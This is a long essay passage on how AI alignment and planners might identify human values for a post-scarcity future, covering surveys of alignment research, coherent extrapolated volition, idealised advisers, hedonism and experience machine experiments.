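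In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common the preferentist approach is. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential papers on training AI with human feedback. They discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it, choosing between two options or "not applicable". The table gives the main results and how often the readers agreed.

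| Question about each paper | Result | Readers' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does it define or describe values? | 79% did not | 75% |
| Can values be measured? | 90% treated them as measurable | 89% |
| Are values preferences or principles? | 82% preferences, 9% principles | 86% |
| Does it use utility maximisation? | 87% did | 84% |
| Does it identify whose values it means? | 91% did not | 80% |
| Does it give the number of human raters? | 29 of the 94 papers did | 64% |
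| Is its description of values thin or thick? | 66% thin, 3% thick | 53% |
| Do values stay fixed or change? | 53% treated them as fixed | 51% |

A "thick" description here places values in the context of the lives and society of the people who hold them. The other five questions were whether there is one kind of value or several, whether the approach is abstract or concrete, whether values belong to individuals or groups, whether an AI could develop values of its own, and whether AI should follow human values at all.

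The last two rows of the table deserve little weight, since the readers agreed on them only about half the time. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85 per cent, but their figures for the separate questions average about 70. All four starting papers are about learning from human feedback, so papers that cite them were likely to treat values as preferences. The counts therefore describe that line of research up to 2024 better than they describe the whole field.

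Some of these researchers knew what they were leaving out. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", one of the four starting papers, acknowledges that its method aligns GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the paid raters and the researchers themselves. Another paper in the sample argues that nobody needs to solve human values before aligning an AI that can do research well enough to avoid catastrophe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that raters are usually judging whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. On this reading, much of what the field misleadingly calls preference learning is already an attempt to teach machines a standard.

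Smart and colleagues recommend turning to anthropology, which studies the values people live by in particular societies. This would address the neglected question of whose values are at stake and supply many of the reasons that preferences leave out. But every society anthropologists have studied has also faced scarcity, so the range above 100 would stay empty.

### Overruling people, or asking them better

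Anyone who sets people's answers aside has to replace them with something else, usually somebody's opinion. An official might hear that Marta wants to live to 90, decide that a life of scarcity has limited her wishes, and give her 900 years. He may be right, but he grew up under scarcity too, and he knows far less about Marta's life than she does. Overriding people's wishes for their own good is paternalism. The list of faults in stated preferences is dangerous when a paternalist uses it, because he can always find one that lets him ignore an answer he dislikes.

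Sen and Nussbaum, who did much to draw attention to adaptive preferences, wanted people to have real opportunities and be free to turn them down, rather than have governments force better lives on them. Under that approach, the official would offer Marta a longer life that she could end whenever she liked. Her stated wish for 90 years would still count as evidence, just as a doctor treats a patient's account of her pain as evidence without assuming that the patient has found the cause.

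Careful questions can improve the evidence. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) had about 4,600 Americans choose between two bundles of different aspects of well-being. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2015), members of the team proposed using such choices to decide how much each aspect should count in an index of well-being, which would be fuller than a few questions about happiness can provide.

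Their 2025 survey refined the method by asking respondents to rate their own past year on each aspect from 0 to 100, then choose between small changes of one to eight points from those levels. Someone who prefers two extra points of her family's happiness to eight extra points of having her traditions honoured must value each point of her family's happiness more than four times as much. Benjamin and colleagues used over half a million such choices by 896 people to work out the relative value of a point for all 126 aspects.

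Family, money and health ranked highest. Parents valued a point of their children's health about 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect. Life satisfaction, which governments and researchers often use to sum up well-being, was worth only about twice the average. Preferences varied much more within groups, such as age groups, than between them, so a planner could not learn what Marta wants from what other women her age want.

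These answers are much better than those a pollster would get by asking people what matters most in life, because each choice was concrete, required respondents to give something up, and started from their current lives. That starting point also limits how the answers can be used. Benjamin and colleagues stress that what people want depends on what they have. Older respondents put more weight on physical health, probably because they had less of it. If medicine made every child healthy, parents would love their children as much as before but would have no reason to give up anything for another point of health. The largest weight in the survey would disappear, and nobody knows which of the other 125 aspects would then matter most. The survey is a good guide to the next eight points, but a world without material limits would involve much larger changes.

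Asking people why they choose something might tell us more than their stated or revealed preferences do. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might look for one that is open and quiet enough for a close conversation. Only the closeness is a value under this definition.

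They tested the idea on 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl considering an abortion asking what she should do, or a parent asking how to handle a ten-year-old who would not do his homework. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked the participant what the reply should take into account. If someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked what good thing the rule protected, or about a time when the participant had lived by it. It wrote up the result as a "values card", a short list of what that person pays attention to when choosing.

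Participants then read stories in which somebody moved from one value to another, and judged whether the person had become wiser. When most agreed that the person had, the researchers recorded a link between the two values. They call the result a moral graph, and it contains 85 values joined by 100 links. Eighty-nine per cent of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if their own value did not come out as the wisest. Relevant experience may also have counted, since a value from a woman who had considered an abortion rose towards the top as more people took part.

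GPT-4 may have influenced these results, since it conducted the interviews and wrote the stories, with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The cards may also be very general. Participants approved of cards written for a different request as often as cards written for the one they had chosen, 38 per cent of the time in both cases. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations, but general advice would produce the same result.

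Still, a card of this kind for Marta's run would be more useful than a record showing that she ran. It might mention the quiet streets, or the moment when she manages to run up a hill she once couldn't. She could look for both in a world where running had no effect on her health. A card about being there when a friend is ill would be harder to use once nobody fell ill, and she would have to work out whether she had valued the care, the friendship or being needed.

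## Would better-informed wants give the answer?

If people's wishes go wrong because they lack information, time or imagination, an obvious remedy is to ask what they would want if they had enough of all three. People already do this for one another. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice when the refrigerator has only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think he would have asked for it if he had known what was there.

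Whether to live for ten thousand years is a harder question of the same kind. Suppose Marta tells a pollster that 120 years would be enough, and a doctor then offers her a treatment that would keep her young for ten thousand. She could be as wrong about that life as the friend was about the refrigerator.

### Informed wants for one person

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill. Mill thought that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one of them, moral considerations aside, then that option is better for her. Later versions, called full-information accounts, hold that what is good for Marta is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts, including what each possible life would be like to live. On these accounts, her informed wanting makes a long life good for her, rather than just being evidence that it is.

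Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, without anyone praising or blaming her, and sees which of her desires survive. Marta may dread a long life because she watched her grandmother spend eight years in a nursing home. If she reminds herself often enough that the treatment would keep her at thirty-five, the dread may wear off. If, after this, she still wants to live only 120 years, Brandt would call her wish rational.

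In 1986, Peter Railton added a step by asking what a fully informed Marta would want the actual Marta to want. This matters because a Marta who already knew everything would have no use for a Portuguese textbook, but she might still want the actual Marta to have one.

Michael Smith applied a similar test to reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). His ideal adviser also makes her desires consistent, so Marta could not keep wanting both to die at 120 and to see the year 3000. Smith expected fully rational people to agree on what anyone in a given situation should do. If he was right, working out one person's informed wants carefully enough would settle the question for everyone in her position. Brandt and Railton did not rely on such agreement, and without it someone has to combine different people's answers.

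### Informed wants for everyone

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a way for a very powerful AI to combine people's better-informed wants. Arbital explains the motive with the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told such a machine to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. Their descendants would have had to live with that choice. Yudkowsky thinks the Greeks should have asked for whatever they would want after learning and reflecting, and that we should do the same.

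The procedure starts from everyone now alive, and the programmers get no extra say. Yudkowsky reached this rule by imagining that members of al-Qaeda were building the machine. He would want them to include all of humanity, so he thought he should do the same.

The machine then predicts how people's wishes would change if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In one of his examples, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a Fred who knew more would ask for box B. In another, Fred hates Steve and has decided to kill him, but wishes he were free of hatred. The machine would give weight to that wish and would not count the murder as something Fred really wants. It would model people together because they change by arguing and spending time with one another.

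A better-informed Marta would know, among other things, how ten thousand years affect a person's memory, whether she could stop early, and whether her son would take the treatment too. She would think about it for years instead of an afternoon. She would hear from other people who had thought about it just as long, and then decide with the courage she wishes she had.

Yudkowsky names three things that make such a prediction less trustworthy. "Spread" means that the prediction could come out several ways, for example if Marta's decision depended on whether she fell in love next spring. "Muddle" means that her wishes conflict, so she would complain whichever life she got. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the present Marta. The distance is very short in the lemonade example, but at a long distance she would find her own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

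Yudkowsky thought a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He gives no formula, but if numbers were multiplied by strength, 10 people with a preference of strength 7 would total 70, and 60 people with a preference of strength 1 would total 60. He also thought the machine should need much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. If people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

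The machine leaves the options open where people's wishes diverge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, notes that nearly everyone might agree on not being turned into paperclips without agreeing on the best pizza toppings. If people's wishes agreed on nothing, the machine would have to stop, because it must not force an answer. The programmers could then try another reasonable definition of "want", though Yudkowsky thought that anyone who needed more than three attempts was incompetent. He also considered a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no.

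He guessed that the result would be a small set of background rules for the world, and that people would decide the details of their own lives. For example, he would like to see a replacement for the present rule that everybody ages and dies. So the procedure would probably make the ten thousand years available to Marta and leave the choice to her. He meant the procedure itself as only a first step, since humanity's extrapolated wish might be for a different one.

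All of this depends on people agreeing about a good deal after they reflect. Yudkowsky's reason to expect such agreement is that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone. However, hatreds cancel only when they are about equally strong, so a large majority's hatred of a small minority would mostly remain. Yudkowsky concedes that if 80 per cent of people stayed selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He still refused to build in a bill of rights, because he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

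In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) doubts that most people will end up aiming at the good. Present agreement may be a poor guide to future agreement, because much of it concerns health, money and safety, which help with almost any aim. A post-scarcity world would already supply most of these, leaving people to decide about the things they agree on least.

### Lives that no one can compare

Even for Marta alone, the procedure needs an adviser who knows vividly what both lives are like. Sobel argued in 1994 that there may be no such person. For example, a first kiss could happen in many different ways, but after someone has experienced a few of them, she can no longer experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone. She therefore cannot compare how each would have felt as her first.

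Connie Rosati made a broader version of the argument in a 1995 paper, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. She compares a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either one. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

Marta's two lives differ at least as much. In the shorter life, at 119, she has begun to give her things away, and she tells her son what she has been meaning to tell him because little time is left. In the longer one, at 9,000, she may not remember what his voice sounded like as a child. To know what both lives are like, the adviser has to feel that time is running out, as it is in the short life, and also that it isn't, as in the long one.

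Norlin replies that Rosati shows such an adviser is hard to imagine but does not prove that she is impossible. He also suggests a lower standard, where being fully informed means knowing everything a person is capable of knowing. This may be good enough for choosing a career. But nobody is now capable of knowing what the six-thousandth year of life feels like, so even if Marta met this standard, she would still be guessing about what she most needs to know.

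Perfect knowledge of both lives wouldn't necessarily settle the question either. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers a man who knows he will prefer being single if he marries and prefer being married if he stays single. Similarly, Marta might long for more time at 119 and wish at 9,000 that she had stopped. An adviser who foresaw both regrets would still have to decide which to take seriously.

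### The order in which she learns things

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) raises another difficulty, which is that two versions of the same person might learn the same things in a different order and end up with different values. In ordinary life, too, the friends someone happens to make at twenty affect which books she reads at thirty and what she thinks of them.

Suppose Marta wants to live 120 years and then reads two honest books about long life. In one, the author recommends living 1,000 years, and in the other, 100. Each book moves her preferred lifespan halfway towards its author's figure. If she reads the 1,000-year book first, her preference rises from 120 to 560 and then falls to 330. If she reads the 100-year book first, it falls from 120 to 110 and then rises to 555. She reads the same pages either way, so the difference comes only from the order.

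Rereading helps by eventually removing the effect of what she wanted at the start, but her answer still depends heavily on which book she read last. If she keeps alternating between the books, she ends up wanting 700 years whenever she finishes one and 400 whenever she finishes the other.

Someone who believes in informed wants could accept this and say that either figure will do. Every order of reading has led Marta to want several centuries, so she can be fairly confident that 120 years was too few. Carlsmith similarly replies that his possible ideal selves might disagree about many things, but hardly any would want to spend their lives eating as many bricks as possible, so he can safely rule that out. How well this reply works depends on how people really change. In the example, each book has the same pull on Marta whatever she read before it. A real book may change how she reads the next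 one, or whether she opens it, and then the wants of two versions of her could keep growing further apart.

### Who decides what counts as better informed?

David Enoch asked in a 2005 paper why anyone who thinks that wants determine what is good should correct those wants first. According to Sobel, Enoch compared this to changing a watch's battery. We do that because there is a correct time that does not depend on the watch. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could not be wrong, even with a flat battery. Similarly, people who insist on improving Marta's wants seem to have some other standard of what is good for her, which they hope her improved wants will match.

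Sobel answers with an example about tasting ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a careful tester has her rinse her mouth between samples and varies their order. These steps help her taste each flavour as it is, and the tester needs no opinion about which one ought to win. Likewise, if Marta turns down the treatment because she pictures 9,900 years of frailty, she is refusing something that nobody has offered her. Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

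Sobel's answer is convincing where Marta has her facts wrong. But Carlsmith points out that people expect idealisation to do much more than correct facts. He lists eight people who seem to be mistaken about their own values, and only one has made a straightforward factual mistake. That man wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. Another of the eight wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't want this. Most people would say that her better self would drop the spite. Yet she couldn't learn which of the two desires to give up from any further information about the world.

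He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who heard about the novel would call its effect brainwashing, but if she read it she would call the effect insight. Somebody has to decide whether being fully informed includes having read the novel, and that decision determines what a fully informed person will value.

Marta could make such decisions herself, but then her present opinions about how to think could not be corrected. If an improved Marta made them, somebody would first have to say what "improved" means. The improved Marta's approval of how she had come about would not be enough, because a woman brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith imagined adding checks, such as having ten copies of himself spend a thousand years on every step of the reasoning, but found no reason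 to stop at ten copies rather than a hundred.

A reader of his essay suggested going in small steps. Marta would first fix whatever was most obviously wrong with her situation, then choose the next step once she was slightly wiser. The reader admitted that even the early steps involve value judgements. This is the most sensible version of the proposal, because the steps are small enough for Marta to see what she is agreeing to. But a long series of them can still take her somewhere she would never have agreed to go.

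### Advice from a stranger

At the end of such a series, Carlsmith pictures "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith would like to create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake and he should build tiny mirrors with patterns of light bouncing between them. The patterns are probably not conscious, and galaxy Joe cannot explain what is good about them, except to say that their goodness is a bit like happiness. Carlsmith cannot tell whether galaxy Joe is a wiser version of himself or an alien that began as him.

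Much smaller changes can give a person wants that their earlier self would find foreign. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on LessWrong, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game ends on a very large board. The hunter-gatherer would have to learn a great deal before he could understand that wish, and he has no obvious reason to treat it as his own. Rosati made the same complaint about ideal advisers. In Norlin's summary, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate wants her to.

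Railton's extra step solves the pie problem, because an adviser who knows that Marta hates chocolate would not want her to order it. Sobel adds that people happily ask locals which restaurants are good, without feeling that the answer comes from an alien will. Rosati's adviser need not be a complete outsider, either. Beaulieu (1997) argues that a person's ideals about who she should be are already part of what motivates her. If Marta wishes she were less timid, a braver adviser reflects a motive she already has.

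These replies work best when Marta could eventually see the point of the advice, as she can after eating at the restaurant. Yudkowsky thought that a human helper should not overrule Fred if he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are too ready to interfere with others for their own good. Yudkowsky did not apply this rule to a machine that could grant any wish. Suppose someone gave Fred a genie that explained why his wish was dangerous but granted it when he insisted. If the wish killed Fred, Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between giving him the genie and shooting him.

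Carlsmith ends up treating his ideal selves as advisers he may listen to or ignore. When a friend worried that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self. This seems right for one person making one choice. But it means that people would still have to decide for themselves even if they knew their idealised preferences, and a planner who hoped to work out the ideal future from those preferences would still have to judge which advisers to trust.

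### What Benjamin Franklin would think

Marta might also reject good advice just because the life it describes is strange to her. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Eutopia is Scary*, imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thinks he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. If so, we should expect a much better future to horrify us in places. His 2004 paper made the same point about Americans in 1800 seeing the year 2000. The abolitionists among them might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. A Last Judge with similar limits could veto an excellent future because part of it disgusted him.

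Yudkowsky tried to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place. He loved the idea of science as public knowledge, so he made it socially unacceptable there to discuss science in public, much as people today avoid giving away the end of a film. After a while he began to think getting rid of textbooks might really be a good idea. He may have discovered something about the pleasure of working things out for oneself, or he may just have got used to his invention.

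He warns that being shocking doesn't make an idea right, and that most possible changes are for the worse, so some of the horror may be justified. In *Utopian hope versus reality*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter imagines how a visitor from the past would see us. The visitor is impressed that we live to eighty and can cross the world in hours, but his own values have almost died out. To him we are like paperclip maximisers who happen to be warm and healthy. We can't answer him by saying that we prefer our values to his, since people tend to approve of much of what their society taught them.

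One way to tell improvement from drift is to look at how the change came about. Franklin owned slaves for much of his life. In 1763 he visited a school for black children in Philadelphia, and wrote that he left with a higher opinion of their natural abilities than he had ever held before. In 1790, about two months before he died, he signed a petition asking Congress to act against slavery. He had learned that a belief people used to excuse slavery was false, and this mattered to him because of values he already held. That gives us more reason to call the change an improvement than if a new generation had simply grown up with different habits.

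Another test Carlsmith discusses is whether the same process could have persuaded people of anything. If an orator could have talked his audience into the opposite view just as easily, their agreement is poor evidence that he is right. Changes in fashion fail this test, but so does love of one's home town, because someone who grew up elsewhere would have loved a different place. Few people would give up that love on learning this. So the test can show that a value came about by chance without showing that anyone would be better off losing it.

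Suppose people in the year 3000 find a wish to die at 120 as shocking as we find slavery. If they can show Marta that she was wrong about something, for instance in thinking that people who live for thousands of years become lonely, she has a reason to change her mind that she can recognise now. But they might only be able to tell her that she would agree with them after living among them for a century. She would probably agree with people who had all chosen to die at 120 if she spent the century with them instead.

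## Is pleasure enough, or are there many separate goods?

Polls, choices and idealised advisers all start from what somebody wants. A planner could instead start from a theory of what makes a life go well, and use it to work out what an ideal future should contain. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes three main theories of this kind. On a desire theory, Marta's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, or would want with better information, so the planner would still have to find out what that is. On hedonism, only pleasure is good for her in itself, and only pain is bad. On an objective list theory, several things are good for her whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

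Hedonism would make the planner's job much easier, because she would only have to know how to produce pleasure. In a plastic world, she could do that by editing brains.

### Engineered bliss

The British philosopher David Pearce has argued since *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including animals. Part of his case rests on hedonic adaptation, the tendency of happiness to drift back towards its earlier level after a change in circumstances. Marta could stop work, get her winter coat for free and never be ill again, and a year later feel about as cheerful as she did when she was a bookkeeper. Pearce wants to change the brain that produces her moods, which abundance alone would leave as it was.

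He proposes "gradients of bliss", in which feelings still rise and fall but never drop below a very high level, rather than the same ecstasy for everyone all day. For example, Marta's feelings might now run from −4, when she has quarrelled with her son, to 6, when they make up. If 20 were added to every feeling, the range would be 16 to 26. Making up would still be ten points better than quarrelling, so she would still have a reason to phone him. But even at her lowest, at 16, she would feel better than she ever did before.

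A few people may already live a little like this. In 2019, doctors in Britain described Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher who had felt hardly any pain or anxiety in her life, and traced this to two genetic variants. She was cheerful and active, but she had burned herself many times without noticing until she smelled the burning. Her case doesn't show that everyone could live this way, and her burns suggest that Pearce's engineers would have to take great care to preserve the warning that pain provides.

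"Wireheading" means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain. Bostrom thinks it could produce far better experiences than drugs do, though many people dismiss it because they picture an addict on a sofa. Astral Codex Ten illustrates his idea with someone who walks through the woods at sunrise, feeling the joy of a first child's birth together with Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity. In the afternoon she walks somewhere else and feels a different mixture. The same technology could supply a sense of meaning, so she need not feel that anything is missing.

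Some neuroscience supports this view. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) cites research describing pleasure as a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to a sensation. If so, engineers could in principle add pleasure to rowing, algebra or a conversation in Portuguese.

People in such a future could add pleasure to lying on the floor as well as to a walk in the woods. A hedonist can prefer the walk only if it brings more pleasure than lying on the floor, or keeps the walker alive to have more pleasure later. Most people who find Bostrom's sunrise attractive probably value the sunrise itself as well as the feeling it gives them, and if they do, they are relying on something other than hedonism.

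Pearce's programme does not depend on hedonism either. Anyone who thinks suffering is bad has a reason to abolish most of it, although respondents in Hornsey and colleagues' surveys seemed to want to keep a little sadness. Hedonists and their critics disagree about whether anything would still be missing once everyone felt wonderful.

### Nozick's machine

The best-known argument that pleasure alone would leave something missing comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), he imagines a tank where "superduper neuropsychologists" stimulate a person's brain to give her any experiences she likes. If Marta plugs in, she can experience a dinner where she speaks perfect Portuguese and her son's in-laws laugh at all her jokes. She will believe it is happening, but her chair at the real dinner will be empty. Nobody needs her to stay outside, because everyone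 else can plug in too.

Nozick expected most people to refuse the experience machine, and he gave three reasons. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. We may also want contact with something deeper than a world people have made.

He then imagined more machines to fill these gaps. A "transformation machine" would turn us into whatever sort of person we wanted to be, and a "result machine" would produce any result in the world that we would have produced ourselves. He thought we would still object, because the machines would be living our lives for us. Bostrom's post-instrumental condition resembles a world where everybody has a result machine.

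The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* presents the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Most people refuse to plug in, and the best explanation is that they value contact with reality for its own sake. The best explanation for why they value it is that it really is good for people. The second inference is more doubtful, since many people can value something that isn't worth valuing.

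In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick held that we want contact with reality because it is important, and he denied that the machine is inadequate just because it fails to give us what we want. Suppose Marta's neighbour would love to plug in. On a desire theory, she would be better off in the machine, but Nozick would say she was missing something even if she never cared about contact with reality. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) treats the experience machine as support for either desire theories or objective list theories, because most people want more than experiences.

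Nozick was right that most people say they would refuse the machine. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 survey of philosophers, 77 per cent of the 1,642 who answered would not enter it and 13 per cent would. When the philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's original story to 79 first-year students in New Zealand, 84 per cent chose reality. But about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as fear that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people. A hedonist can reply that these refusals had little to do with valuing reality for its own sake.

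### Waking up in the tank

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in North Carolina, reversed the experience machine thought experiment. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along, and then asked whether they would want to be unplugged. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent of those told nothing about their real lives chose reality, compared with 13 per cent of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison. Those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco split evenly.

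De Brigard concluded that people preferred to keep the life they knew, whether or not it was real. Psychologists call this status quo bias. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, gives an everyday example. Researchers gave students mugs or chocolate bars at random, and only about a tenth swapped when they had the chance. Because the items were assigned at random, the students' prior preferences alone can't explain why so few swapped.

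De Brigard's groups had only 24 students each, though, so a single student accounts for the difference between the 54 per cent who chose an unknown reality and the 50 per cent who chose Monaco. And reversing the story makes the bias favour the machine rather than removing it, as Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to give neither side this advantage. His students read about a stranger called Boris who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has enjoyed himself far more in the machine. Boris must now choose one for the rest of his life, and he will forget having chosen. About 55 per cent of the students said the machine would be best for Boris himself.

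Only 16 per cent had picked it in Nozick's version, so the changes moved about 40 per cent of answers. In his slides for a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) divides up that difference. Cleaning up distracting details in the story accounted for 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and splitting Boris's past equally between the two lives for another 12. Only the last directly measures status quo bias. Choosing for a stranger probably reduces the bias too, since nobody is attached to Boris's present life, so the bias may account for anything from 12 to 24 points. Even so, 45 per cent of the students wanted Boris to give up a vastly more enjoyable life for a real one, which on a hedonist view would be a plain mistake.

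The 55 per cent need not be hedonists. Rowland suggests they may think reality is good for Boris but that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. To test this, he rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland gave respondents no option to say "it makes no difference", which is what a hedonist should answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious mistake. Rowland's defence is that he asked everyone to explain their answer, and only one of the 73 said that either life would do. A better criticism is what Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call the "freebie problem". When both lives are equally pleasant, choosing the real one sacrifices no pleasure, so someone who thinks there is a slight chance that reality matters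 will choose it. Rowland's result suggests that most people give reality some weight, but that weight could be very small.

They may also give more weight to other people than to reality. The philosopher Basil Smith argued in 2011 that De Brigard's students were not biased but reasonably unwilling to lose everyone they knew. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports an online test of this idea, in which 42 per cent of 140 Americans would accept a permanent place in a machine with simulated versions of their favourite people. Weijers told 101 others that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and could not be contacted, and 68 per cent accepted. In the first group, people who had recently felt depressed or were interested in virtual reality were more likely to plug in, but Weijers checked so many traits that these links may be due to chance.

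| Situation | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer | 79 students | 16% |
| Already in the machine, real life unknown | 24 students | 46% |
| Already in the machine, real life in prison | 24 students | 87% |
| Already in the machine, real life rich in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Boris, with the machine far more enjoyable | about 80 students | 55% |
| Boris, with both lives equally happy | 81 people online | 10% |
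| A place in a machine for one | 140 people online | 42% |
| The same, after family and friends have left | 101 people online | 68% |

The samples and wordings differ, so the table is a poor guide to the exact size of the effects. Still, no single bias explains all the results. People choose the machine more often when it is much more pleasant and less often when it means losing the people they love. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds risk aversion to the list of distractions, which seems fair because nobody has tried the machine.

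Philosophers are no better at ignoring such distractions. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr tested the claim that their training protects them. Philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the story. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers misread or resisted some part of the story, compared with 39 per cent of the others.

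An experiment without a tank avoids most of these problems. An entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2023), a public register of economics experiments, appears to describe its design. Participants chose whether a man called Alex would receive books with handwritten notes to him from their authors or books with forged notes. Alex preferred the genuine notes, but he would never find out which he had unless someone told him. Participants could get him the genuine notes by reducing his cash bonus. *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, by Arrieta Zefferino, reports that 42 per cent of participants treated Alex's welfare as independent of what he believed, 22 per cent treated it as depending only on his beliefs, and 29 per cent cared about both. So about seven in ten thought that something Alex would never experience could make his life better.

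This matters for the design of a good future because most virtual worlds would differ from Nozick's tank. The blog Hands and Cities points out that being in a machine leaves a lot open, including whether other conscious people are there and whether the person knows she is in it. Marta could meet her real son in a simulated forest, and both could know that the trees weren't real. Nozick thought a shared illusion would be less objectionable than a private one, though still objectionable. Marta and her son would be under no illusion, and the only thing missing would be real trees.

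### One perfect moment

Hedonism looks worse when something very powerful acts on it. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a "Golem Genie" that will enforce any moral theory literally and forever, throughout the universe. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running the most pleasurable experience in a loop. If told to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it rewires people to want only to lie quietly on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm take our dislike of these outcomes as a sign that human values are too complex for any short principle to capture.

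In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky also claims that leaving out one value could lose almost everything. His example is boredom. Suppose a machine has learned everything people care about except their dislike of repetition. It finds the best moment by every other standard and replays it forever. Elsewhere he compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90 per cent like your friend.

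The error from ignoring repetition grows with each repeat. Suppose an hour at dinner with her son is worth 10 to Marta, an hour of running 9 and an hour of Portuguese 7, and each repeat of an activity is worth half as much as the time before. If she has three hours, she does best to spend one on each, for a total of 26. A machine that ignores repetition would give her three hours of dinner, which it scores at 30 but which are worth only 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5 to her. After a hundred hours of dinner, the machine's total would be 1,000, while the actual value to Marta would be just under 20.

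Complexity and fragility are separate claims about value. If twenty goods simply added up, value would be complex but not fragile, because losing one good would leave the value of the others intact. The town's values were very simple but still fragile, because it needed both comfort and company.

A hedonist can also deny that the perfect loop is bad. They would say that nobody inside it is bored, because every time feels like the first, and that it only horrifies a spectator who imagines sitting through the repeats. This is a good answer to the objection that the loop would be tedious, but not to the objection that nothing ever happens next. Marta's son, for example, would never forgive her if the perfect moment were the one just before he does.

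A more practical reply is that these disasters require an extreme optimiser. Muehlhauser and Helm say their genie has two special properties, "superpower" and "literalness". There are 27 ways to fill Marta's three hours with the three activities. A machine with the same blind spot that picked at random from the evenings it scored at 26 or more would give her 23.4 on average. Picking at random from all 27 would give her 21.9. Both are much better than the 17.5 she gets from a machine that always picks its top-scoring evening. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, proposed in 2016 that AI systems should choose at random among their better options for similar reasons.

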